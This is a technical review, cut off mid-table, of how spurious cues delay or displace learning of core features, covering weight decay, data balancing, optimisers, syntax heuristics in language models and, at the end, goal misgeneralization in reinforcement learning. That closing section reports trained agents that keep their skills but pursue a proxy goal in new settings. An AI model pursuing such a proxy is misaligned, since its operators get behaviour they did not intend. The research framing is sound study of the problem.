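In ordinary gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. An extension of the two-margin calculation suggests that this penalty removes only some of the cues that no longer decide predictions, even though such cues are almost superfluous.

In a two-layer network, doubling the output of a group of neurons requires weights only √2 times as large in each layer, which doubles the sum of squares. The smallest possible penalty is therefore proportional to the output. Let c be the penalty per unit of core output, and s the penalty per unit of cue output. In a network without a cue, training settles where a little more core margin would save exactly as much loss as it costs, so that

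1 − φ(γc) = c.

Adding a small amount of cue output would save (2λ − 1)(1 − φ(γc)), or (2λ − 1)c, per unit, and would cost s. The network therefore keeps the cue if

s/c < 2λ − 1,

and drops it otherwise. Stronger weight decay raises s and c by the same factor, so it doesn't change which cues survive, unless it is so strong that the network can't keep the core feature either.

At λ = 0.9, weight decay removes the cue only if the penalty per unit of output is at least 80% as large for the cue as for the core feature. At λ = 0.6, 20% is enough. Simple features usually need less weight for the same output, so a reliable and simple cue should survive. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that a reliable cue persists even with regularisation.

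For the parity task, we can roughly estimate when weight decay would remove the cue. Neurons that weight k bits equally can compute their parity with a weight-decay penalty proportional to (k − 1)√k. By this measure, the penalty for the four-bit cue is about a fifth of that for the ten-bit core parity, so weight decay would remove the cue when λ is below about 0.6. The cue faded near that value in the experiments, but the match may be a coincidence. There may be ways to build either parity with a smaller penalty, and the standard Boolean runs used no weight decay. The estimate also assumes that no neuron serves both features and that training runs until the weights settle.

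With a fixed training set, weight decay may even keep the network relying on the cue, because fitting the data with the cue can require smaller weights than fitting it without, as in the linear classifiers studied by Nagarajan and colleagues.

Truong and Truong take the opposite view. In their theory, a network first reaches a solution that relies on the cue and has large weights, and weight decay then gradually moves it to a solution with smaller weights that relies on the core feature. Each step shrinks the squared weights by a fixed proportion, so the delay is proportional to

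log(V_cue/V_core) / (learning rate × weight decay),

where V_cue and V_core are the sums of squared weights in the two solutions. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay.

The theory depends on V_cue being larger than V_core, but the paper is inconsistent about this. In one remark, it justifies the assumption by arguing that cues concentrate large weights in a few directions. In another, it says networks find the cue first because the cue solution has smaller weights. If the second remark is right, weight decay does not push the network away from the cue.

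The experiments don't support the theory either. Truong and Truong also varied the strength of weight decay in their coloured-border task, where the colour matched the label 95% of the time.

| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 26–44% |

The theory predicts that networks should keep the cue in the first row and drop it in the second. Instead, accuracy was highest with the weakest weight decay, and the delay was not inversely proportional to weight decay, although the theory predicts that it should be. On Waterbirds, the size of the weights changed over training as the theory predicts, but the network did not switch from relying on the background to relying on the bird. The paper attributes these failures to the lack of a clear difference in weight size between the two solutions.

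The theory is more plausible for modular arithmetic, which the paper also discusses. There, the network first memorises training examples, and its weights grow with the size of the problem because it has to store more entries. Weight decay can then favour a general rule that needs smaller weights. A spurious cue, by contrast, is already a general rule, and it often needs smaller weights than the core feature.

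## Which training choices change the delay or the reliance on the cue?

A training choice can help by making the hidden layers learn the core feature sooner, which shortens the delay, or by making the network rely more on a core feature it already represents. Most published comparisons report only final accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these effects.

### Refitting the last layer

Practitioners usually refit the last layer by logistic regression on balanced examples, with a penalty on large weights. Qiu and colleagues measured the average last-layer weight of core and cue neurons before and after refitting. They also refitted the layer on the original training distribution, where the cue is still reliable.

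| Task | Last layer | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parities | As trained | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Parities | Refitted on original distribution | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Parities | Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircases | As trained | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Staircases | Refitted on original distribution | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Staircases | Refitted on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

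All the weights shrink, but on balanced data the cue's weights shrink almost to zero, so refitting works mainly by disconnecting the cue neurons. The ratios of 57 and 17 are rough because they depend on a weight rounded to 0.01.

The improvement was largest early in training, and the two-margin calculation suggests why. At λ = 0.9, the cue determines the predictions until the core margin reaches 1.42. If the core margin is 0.5, the network is right on only half of the balanced examples, and removing the cue's output makes it right on all of them. Once the core margin is above 1.42, the predictions are already correct, so removing the cue's output can't improve them.

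Last-layer retraining makes predictions follow the core feature sooner, but it doesn't make the hidden layers learn faster. When the core feature is a parity, retraining can't help during the part of the plateau before the feature can be decoded from the hidden layer.

### Balancing the data

Balancing the data before training sets λ to 0.5. The cue then has no gradient of its own and can't weaken the core feature's gradient. If the balanced examples are fresh, the delay is zero by definition, because it is measured against training on this same task.

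People usually have to rebalance the data they already have. Suppose that at λ = 0.9 each minority example counts nine times as much as each majority example. The core signal keeps its full strength, but the gradient depends heavily on a few examples, so its variance rises by a factor of 1/(4λ(1 − λ)), or about 2.8. For the ten-bit parity and a neuron whose weights all equal 1, the signal matches the noise after about 64 million examples instead of 23 million.

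That is the same number as for a network that trains on the original data and has already learned the cue. Its error is 0.9 on minority examples and 0.1 on majority examples, so each minority example already counts nine times as much in its gradient. Reweighting gives the same gradient at 2.8 times the size. It should therefore shorten the delay if small steps limit training, but not if noise does. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal is even worse in this respect, because it leaves only a fifth of the data.

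Reweighting reliably changes what the network ends up using. For large core margins, the best cue output is ½ · log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is zero on balanced data. Partial balancing achieves much of this reduction. Raising the minority's share from 1% to 10% cuts the best cue output from 2.3 to 1.1 and, once the cue is learned, makes the core gradient nine times as large. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a staircase network on data with different values of λ and also found that the first few minority examples helped most.

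Yang and colleagues compared balancing during training with last-layer retraining on several image tasks, partly using results from earlier benchmarks. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a nearby object are cues to whether a car is an urban or a country model. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
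| Last layer refitted on balanced training images | 90.4% | 80.1% | 44.5% |
| Groups balanced throughout training | 86.3% | 85.0% | 73.9% |

On UrbanCars, refitting achieved only about a third of the improvement from balancing throughout, possibly because the hidden layers had learned too little about the cars themselves. On Waterbirds, refitting did better than balancing, perhaps because the pretrained hidden layers already represented birds well, while balancing repeatedly showed the network the same 56 waterbirds on land.

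### Finding the minority from an early checkpoint

Both remedies require cue labels for at least some of the data. Early-checkpoint methods are meant to work without these labels. Just Train Twice, described earlier, uses the mistakes of a briefly trained network. Yang and colleagues' SPARE groups the examples in each class by the network's output after an epoch or two, then samples the smaller groups more often.

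These methods assume that the network learns the cue in a separate first phase. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition under which the network learns the cue first. When this condition holds, the expected margin is positive on majority examples and negative on minority examples for some time after training starts. During that time, the loss is below 0.69 on majority examples and above it on minority examples, where 0.69 is the loss of a network that gives both classes equal probability.

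Just Train Twice depends on this phase more than SPARE does. In the two-margin model, majority examples have margin γc + γs and minority examples have margin γc − γs. Just Train Twice works only while γs is larger than γc, because otherwise the network classifies the minority correctly. SPARE needs only the gap of 2γs between the groups to exceed the spread of outputs within each group, so in principle it can work even when the network learns both features at once. With staircases, however, the spread is wider in a half-trained network, because the terms of the core feature it has learned are right for some examples and wrong for others.

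Qiu and colleagues found that such methods identify the minority in the parity task but not in the difficult staircase task. Just Train Twice and SPARE also did well on Waterbirds and coloured digits. But in the task with two stacked photographs, the overlap score again stayed below 0.5, and retraining with the best guess left worst-group accuracy at 53%. The researchers also tested two methods that rank examples by their loss or by how much two networks disagree on them. These tended to put minority examples near the top, but the researchers supplied the true number of examples to select, which a practitioner wouldn't know.

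Debiasing can lower a network's correlation with the core feature. In the staircase task, four earlier debiasing methods gave core correlations between −0.31 and 0.28, compared with 0.56 without debiasing. For the photographs, they gave correlations between −0.22 and 0.15, compared with 0.375 without debiasing.

A negative score means the network tends to predict the opposite of the core feature. The three-bit staircase shows how this could happen. A network that has learned only x₁ is wrong in two of the eight rows. If those two rows count six times as much as the others, x₁ agrees with the label on only a third of the reweighted data. A second network that learned to predict the opposite of x₁ would have a core correlation of −0.5.

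One objection is that staircases are an unfair test because the cues in common benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. Qiu and colleagues agree that the cues are simpler, but see this as a bias in how researchers chose the benchmarks. The methods do work on those benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds, 90.3% on CelebA and 76.9% on UrbanCars, compared with 83.1%, 81.5% and 55.8% for Just Train Twice.

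On UrbanCars, which has two spurious cues, using a later checkpoint in Just Train Twice reduced the reliance on the object but increased the reliance on the background. With a checkpoint from the first epoch, accuracy fell by 8 points when only the background was unusual and by 13 when only the object was. With a checkpoint from the second epoch, it fell by 23 and 5 points. The drops with SPARE were smaller, at 5 and 3 points.

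Better evidence for the reply comes from a cue that occurs naturally in the data. Yang and colleagues trained a network from random weights on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes. After eight epochs, SPARE's groups showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and so misclassified many frogs. Resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.4%.

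This shows that some natural cues are simple enough for methods that look for early separation, but not how common such cues are. These methods would have missed a staircase-like cue in the same photographs because it would not have separated early.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tries to strengthen the first phase instead of waiting for it. Its first network gives extra weight to examples with low loss, so it relies even more on the cue. A second network then trains on what the first one doesn't explain. The method uses both networks to score each example's difficulty separately for the cue and the core feature, then uses these scores to select a small training set. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on the selected 10% of the data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points. If the core feature has a staircase structure, however,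 examples can also have low loss because they agree with its first terms, so the extra weight could amplify both features.

None of these results measures the delay, because they are final accuracies after a second round of training. These methods can also take more total computation than training for longer. Yang and colleagues report that, not counting the search for good settings, Just Train Twice takes five to six times as much computation as ordinary training, and SPARE takes about the same amount.

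### Adam instead of plain gradient descent

The optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones.

Adam should offset part of the slowdown, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, learning a cue with λ = 0.9 cuts the average step towards the core feature to 0.6 of its former size, compared with 0.36 without Adam. With nearly exact gradients, the step would hardly shrink at all. But Adam scales signal and noise together, so it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to tell them apart.

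*The Rich and the Simple* compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on its 50-bit staircase task. The training set was fixed at 10,000 strings, and each optimiser used the learning rate that worked best for it. The paper mainly compares them at the lowest training loss both reached, but also gives results after 80,000 epochs.

| Measure | SGD, equal loss | Adam, equal loss | SGD, final | Adam, final |
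| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| Decoded core correlation | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Decoded cue correlation | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

The comparison at equal loss doesn't measure the delay. The final results come after equal numbers of epochs but don't show when either network learned the core feature. SGD's scores barely changed between the two measurements, so its network had probably stopped learning the core feature rather than just being slow. That would fit with the network having memorised the roughly 1,000 minority strings.

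The training curves show that the Adam networks also learned the cue early but soon lost most of it. Cue neurons may therefore be less permanent with Adam than in Qiu and colleagues' SGD runs. The size of Adam's advantage depended on the initial weights. With PyTorch's default weights, the final decoded core correlation was 0.75 for SGD and 0.94 for Adam.

The paper's theory explains only part of this. For two classes of points with one coordinate that is easy to use and one that is harder, the paper proves that gradient descent ends up using only the easy coordinate. A simplified version of Adam, which moves every weight by the same amount, uses both. But the proof assumes a loss that gives every example the same weight however well the network already classifies it. Under that loss, learning the easy coordinate can't weaken the training signal for the harder one, so the theorem covers the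 effect of unequal gradients but not the mechanism behind the delay.

On other datasets, the results were mixed:

| Dataset | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits stacked on vehicles, λ = 0.95 | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a cue to toxicity. SGD also did 11 points worse on that dataset on average across groups, so some of the gap may reflect generally poor training. On MultiNLI, the averages differed by less than two points, so the gap there is better evidence that Adam reduces reliance on the cue.

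Adam doesn't protect a network from a cue that is harder to distinguish from the core feature. Qiu and colleagues used Adam by default in their experiments with stacked pictures, including the difficult photograph task, where the cue still did considerable harm.

### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks on parities with λ = 0.9 at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.75. They used 10,000 training examples and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. Larger learning rates gave higher accuracy on balanced data, which ranged from 55.3% to 85.7% (a core correlation of 0.11 to 0.71).

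They attribute this to confident mistakes, which arise because large steps quickly push the cue output too high. At λ = 0.9, the minority accounts for half of the total error at the best cue output, but for 99% if the output overshoots to three times that value. Nearly all of the gradient then pushes against the cue, and a large step can undo much of what the cue neurons have learned. In their image experiments, minority examples' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with final accuracy on balanced data.

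This account better explains how a network could lose the cue than how it gains the core feature. The theorem about gradients assumes that the core part of the network has already settled, whereas Qiu and colleagues assume that the cue part has. Overconfidence in the cue also weakens the core gradient. Each time the cue neurons break up, that gradient may recover and neurons may become free to learn something else. In one network trained on coloured digits with a large learning rate, neurons that mainly responded to the digit nearly always kept doing so, while neurons that mainly responded to the colour often changed. Qiu and colleagues' finding that cue neurons rarely change may therefore depend on their learning rate of 0.0001.

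A large learning rate seems to matter mostly at the start of training. Barsbey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at different points. Training at the larger rate for only the first 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the data, gave the network almost the full benefit.

Other settings achieved similar accuracy. On coloured digits with λ = 0.975, the researchers varied one setting at a time and recorded the lowest and highest accuracy on balanced data:

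| Setting varied | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| Batch size | 68.4% | 90.3% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 71.7% | 89.7% |

Adding a weight penalty to a high learning rate gave 94.3%. These results are more favourable to weight decay than those from Truong and Truong's coloured-border experiments, where accuracy was highest with the weakest decay. With a fixed dataset, the effect of weight decay probably depends on whether it makes it harder to memorise the minority examples or easier to rely on the cue.

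Barsbey and colleagues trained every network until it fitted its training set, so their experiments compare final solutions rather than learning times. When gradients are nearly exact, doubling a small learning rate halves the number of steps needed to learn any feature, so it also halves the delay in steps. To show that the learning rate changes how much a cue interferes, researchers would therefore have to compare the ratio T(λ)/T(0.5) at different rates, which they don't report.

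### Pretraining

Pretraining can shorten the delay, as the image runs described earlier suggest, but it can also make the cue available sooner. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SPARE could separate the groups after one or two epochs in pretrained networks, compared with eight in the network trained from random weights on Restricted ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the datasets differed. Early separation can be consistent with Qiu and colleagues' observation that pretrained networks' predictions correlate little with the cue, because a cue can shift the outputs enough to separate the groups without changing many predictions.

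Other training choices can still matter when a model is pretrained. When Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% depending on the learning rate.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that pretraining might even favour the cue. Its example is a persona that runs through all the fine-tuning texts although the task doesn't require it. The paper assumes that such a correlation differs more from what the pretrained model predicts than the task does, and so produces a larger gradient. If so, the model could learn the cue first even when it isn't the simpler feature, and the order of learning would depend on the pretraining data.

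## Do language models learn heuristics before syntax?

To predict text, a language model has to learn whether a verb should be singular or plural. After "The letter from the teacher", the verb should be "is", and matching it to either noun gives the right answer. After "The letter from the teachers", the verb should still be "is", because the subject is "letter", but matching it to the nearest noun would give "are". Using the nearest noun is a heuristic that relies on a spurious cue, while the core feature is the grammatical subject. Both give the same verb form in most ordinary sentences.

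For English verbs, language models learn the heuristic before the syntax. As in the Boolean tasks, this order alone isn't evidence that the heuristic delays learning the syntax. To test for a delay, researchers also need to compare the model with one for which the heuristic was less useful or unavailable.

### The order of learning in public checkpoints

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at many points during training. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested ten Pythia training runs for each model size from 14 million to 410 million weights. They scored each combination of singular and plural nouns separately instead of averaging over all sentences.

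At first, the models preferred the more common form of each verb, such as "is" over "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. For "is" and "are", accuracy rose sharply when a plural subject was followed by another plural noun, and fell sharply when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. Accuracy improved on all combinations only after that. Boolean networks go through the same dip on minority examples when they learn the cue, and in both cases average accuracy hides the dip.

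The timing for longer verbs suggests that the models were relying on short word sequences at this stage. Pythia reads text in pieces called tokens, and some singular verbs, such as "admires", take up two. When the model predicts the ending of one of these verbs, the noun is two tokens back instead of one. The models began to follow the noun later for these verbs.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) had reported a more general version of this order a year earlier. It found that networks learn to use the statistics of their data from simple to complex, and proved that for text these statistics correspond to the frequencies of increasingly long token sequences. However, the order may depend on the data. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on an artificial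 grammar, and the models learned the most abstract, global regularities before the local ones.

A stricter test, from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), shows when Pythia models begin to use the subject to choose a verb. A model has to choose the right verb after both "The letter from the teacher" and "The letters from the teacher". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun chooses the same verb both times, so it scores zero. Up to step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model had a median score of 96.9%.

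These models learned the rule within the first 2% of their 143,000 training steps. If they needed 2,000 steps with the heuristic available, the heuristic can't have delayed them by more than 2,000 steps. This limit applies to short sentences with one phrase between subject and verb, and rarer constructions may take much longer to learn.

The heuristic still influenced some predictions at the end of training. The median score had fallen to 91.7%, and the score of a model with a billion weights fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The remaining errors were on sentences where the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

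*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found another kind of late generalisation. It splits grammar test items by the model's exposure to them in the training text, and accuracy consistently rises first on the exposed items. Like the Pythia studies, it follows ordinary training runs without a comparison in which the heuristic is missing, so all of this evidence shows the order of learning but not whether the heuristic delays syntax.

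### Suppressing syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with BERT's learning of syntax. BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and they trained it on Wikipedia and books with 15% of the tokens hidden.

BERT combines information from different words through attention heads, and some heads come to specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they recorded which other word each head linked most strongly to each word in a sentence. For each grammatical relation, they then picked the head that most often linked words to the right partner. The score is the share of all words that these heads link to the right partner, measured on 1,000 newspaper documents.

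In all three training runs, this score jumped within a short period, while the loss fell steeply. A second jump followed in accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs, such as "The girls hurt themselves" and "The girls hurt herself". The model's attention therefore reflected grammar before its predictions did. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures.

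The researchers tested whether the first jump caused the second by adding a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
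| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, so BERT seems to need it for grammar. Encouraging it throughout training made the model much worse at predicting words. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. This short suppression also made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly once it ended. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and long enough suppression prevented it.

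Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with another strategy. When they used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the loss began to fall steeply at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. At about the same time, the model got better at filling in a hidden word from long stretches of context, and only later from shorter ones. They take this as a sign that the model was using distant words related in meaning. The worst models were those trained with a penalty that ended in the middle of this transition.

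The experiment shows more than the order in which BERT learns the two strategies, because changing one changed when the other was learned. But this differs from the delay in the Boolean tasks, where a cue weakens the core feature's gradient only after the network has learned the cue. In ordinary training, BERT's syntactic attention appeared well after step 10,000, so at step 6,000 there was little of it to delay the other strategy. The penalty may instead have taught the other strategy directly, because a head that can't attend to a word's grammatical partners has to attend to something else, often a word further away.

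Chen and colleagues also reverse the roles by treating syntactic attention as the simple strategy, and they never removed a heuristic such as following the nearest noun. They attribute the benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic attention to associations the model learns in the meantime, which later help it acquire syntax. If so, the other strategy is less like a spurious cue than like the early terms of a staircase function, which make the later terms easier to learn.

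In 2025, Gopalani and Hu found the same order in small transformers. Yao and colleagues later found that the attention heads responsible for verb agreement can change long after a model has mastered it, so the structure a model learns may not stay fixed. In the billion-weight Pythia model, two heads were mainly responsible for agreement early in training, and a different head was mainly responsible later.

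*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that local patterns delay the learning of deeper ones. It calls short word-sequence patterns "syntactic", which is nearly the opposite of the usage here. According to its theory, the loss has the highest curvature in the directions that correspond to these patterns, so they dominate the gradient and the model makes little progress on dependencies between distant words. It proposes leaving the easy tokens out of the loss or removing redundant markers from the text, which it says shortens this period of slow progress. Weakening the heuristic is the right kind of test, but leaving out easy tokens also gives the hard ones a larger share of the loss, so faster learning wouldn't by itself prove that the easy patterns had been interfering.

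### How many counterexamples a model needs

The language-model experiment closest to varying λ is an older one on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also used the published RoBERTa model, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a new task) to sort sentences into two classes.

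In every task, a linguistic feature determined the class, and a surface feature agreed with it. For example, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 tasks. The researchers either left the training set unchanged or replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of its sentences with ones on which the two features disagreed and only the linguistic one gave the right class. In the terms used here, λ was 1, 0.999, 0.997 or 0.99.

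The test set contained only sentences where the features disagree. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature, which would give a core correlation of 0. For each amount of pretraining, models switched from one feature to the other within a fairly narrow range.

| Words of pretraining | Share of disagreeing examples at the switch | Agreement rate λ at the switch |
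| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | Switch incomplete at 1% | Below 0.99 |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% | 0.99 to 0.997 |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 0.99 to 0.997 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.997 to 0.999 |
| About 30 billion | Partly switched at 0% | 1 |

The models followed the surface feature even though they could learn the linguistic one. In control tasks, where no surface feature competed with the linguistic feature, nearly all of them learned it almost perfectly. The exceptions were two of the four linguistic features in models pretrained on less than 100 million words, and the researchers excluded those cases from the comparison.

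Together with the controls, these results are the best evidence from language that a cue can keep a model from using a core feature within a given amount of training. After five passes through the training data, a model learns the linguistic feature when it appears alone but not when a surface feature agrees with it 99.9% of the time. The results give only a lower bound on the delay, because Warstadt and colleagues scored the models after fine-tuning and didn't record when they began to rely on each feature. A model that ended up following the surface feature might have switched with more training.

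The model might also never have switched to the core feature. At λ = 0.999, only 10 of about 10,000 training sentences contradict the surface feature, and a model can easily memorise them. The weakened gradient would have a similar effect, because a fully learned surface feature would leave only 0.4% of the core feature's gradient if the factor 4λ(1 − λ) held for these models. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

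Models relied on some surface features much more than others. Most ignored sentence length even when it predicted the class perfectly, but strongly favoured capitalisation (whether the sentence was in title case). The published RoBERTa model usually relied on the linguistic feature rather than the word "the", even at λ = 1. The fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples that could have taught it to do this, so the preference must come from pretraining. Which of two features is easier to learn therefore depends on the weights a model starts from.

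Later experiments on other tasks had similar results. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reviews work from 2022 to 2024 in which transformers pretrained on ordinary text also tended to learn the syntactic rule when they learned to turn statements into questions.

### Late syntax from data that fit both rules

That question task has become the standard way to study whether models trained from random weights learn a heuristic or syntax. To turn "The dog can chase the cats that can't swim" into a question, a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules produce "Can the dog chase the cats that can't swim?" For "The dog that can't swim can run", the main-clause rule gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?", but the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim can run?"

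The training data contain only questions of the first kind, so λ is 1, and the researchers test the models on the second kind. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers strongly preferred rules based on word order. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed that such studies had ended training too soon, by stopping once the model did well on sentences like those in training. When they continued to 300,000 steps, average accuracy on the new kind of sentence reached about 80%, on tasks where earlier work had reported less than 20%. Models of medium depth switched to hierarchical rules most often, and very shallow or very deep ones rarely did.

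Errors on minority examples can't have caused this late switch, because a model that moves the first auxiliary gets every training question right. Something else in training must favour syntax.

Models may learn the syntactic rule from words outside the questions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja et al., 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks of this type. Models chose the syntactic rule consistently only when they had to predict every word, including those of the original statement. On English questions, these models averaged about 75% on the new kind of sentence. Models that only had to produce the question, or only its first word, mostly failed. In half of the training examples, the model just has to repeat a statement, and some of these statements have a clause after the subject, as in "The dog that can't swim can run". Knowing which words belong together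 helps the model predict the second "can" or the verbs in such sentences.

Ahuja and colleagues also offer a reason why models eventually favor syntax. For the simpler task of predicting the verb at the end of a sentence, they wrote two grammars by hand. One uses nested phrases, and the other builds sentences word by word and matches each verb to the nearest noun. They scored each grammar on its simplicity and its fit to the data, both expressed as log-probabilities.

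| Training data | Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 sentence types | Nested phrases | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| 120 sentence types | Word by word | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| 12 sentence types | Nested phrases | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| 12 sentence types | Word by word | −190 | −30 | −220 |

With 120 types, the nested grammar fits slightly worse but is much simpler. Transformers trained on these data followed the syntactic rule. With 12 types, a third grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other, beats both with a total of −172, and transformers trained on those data had no clear preference. The heuristic is simpler as a rule for one verb, but not as part of a description of the whole language.

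Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the syntactic rule comes late, or why some runs never switch. They trained 50 models on each of several versions of the question data and concluded that different sentences in the data lead the model towards different rules. When none of the statements to be repeated had a clause between the main subject and its verb, all 50 models failed to learn the syntactic rule. When all of the statements had one, most models learned the rule. According to Qin and colleagues, a model trained on only one type of statement learns the corresponding rule right away. When the data mix both types, the two rules compete, and accuracy on the new sentences can keep rising and falling for the rest of training.

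On the original data, every run first fell to 0% on the new sentences, which means it always followed the first-auxiliary rule. Some runs began to switch only after that. The results also depended on how many different sentence structures the statements contained. With fewer than five, models memorised them and learned neither rule. With about five to twenty, training was unstable. With 50 or more, models reliably settled on one rule.

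The mixing experiment comes close to testing whether the heuristic interferes. Replacing just 1% of the statements with ones that have no clause in the middle made models much less likely to end up with the syntactic rule. The other 99% still supported syntax, so the models lost almost no evidence for it, and the added sentences must have done the harm. It is puzzling that so few sentences mattered, because all 50,000 training questions already lacked a clause in the middle. The result also concerns which rule models had at the end of training. Only the claim that models learn the rule straight away from unmixed data concerns timing.

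Ahuja and colleagues compare learning times more clearly. They added 10,000 examples that fit only the syntactic rule to the original 100,000. The models then used that rule perfectly after a few thousand steps, whereas with the original data many were still unreliable after 300,000. If all the added examples were questions, λ fell from 1 to about 0.83. The added examples make the heuristic less reliable, but they also show the model how to form questions from a kind of sentence for which it had seen no questions before. The speed-up could come from either effect, whereas in the Boolean tasks a change in λ changes only the cue.

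The same researchers searched the models for sets of attention heads that followed each rule, switching off the other heads and leaving all the weights unchanged. With the original data, they found a set that followed the first-auxiliary rule from about step 6,000. From about step 9,000, they also found a set that followed the syntactic rule perfectly, although the full model then got only 5% of the new sentences right. The same procedure found neither in networks with random weights. So the model could compute the syntactic rule early in training, and most of the delay was in starting to use it for predictions.

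Both sets of heads remained until the end of training, much as cue neurons do in the Boolean networks. After adding the 10,000 syntactic examples, the researchers tried 128 settings of their search method and found no set of heads that followed the first-auxiliary rule. The model may never have learned the cue as a separate rule because it was wrong so often, in which case the model had nothing to unlearn.

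## Does the delay explain why trained agents pursue the wrong goal?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making the actions that led to more reward more likely. Agents sometimes come out of this training pursuing the wrong goal. A delay in learning the intended goal doesn't explain the best-known cases, because the agent had learned an easier goal that earned full reward throughout training, so it made no errors that more training could have corrected. A delay could matter when the easier goal sometimes fails during training, but in experiments on such cases, researchers have mostly recorded how the finished agents behave, not when their behavior changed.

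Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal, and so gets little reward. That goal is a proxy that correlated with the intended goal during training. If an agent instead gets stuck or wanders about, its skills have failed to carry over, which is a different problem.

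Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a program with no goal. In a small grid world, their method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and a 0.07 probability to one that got stuck. The method is hard to use in complex environments because it needs a probability for every possible goal.

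### Coins, cheese and keys

The main experiments use simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so the agents can't succeed by memorising a few levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Change after training |
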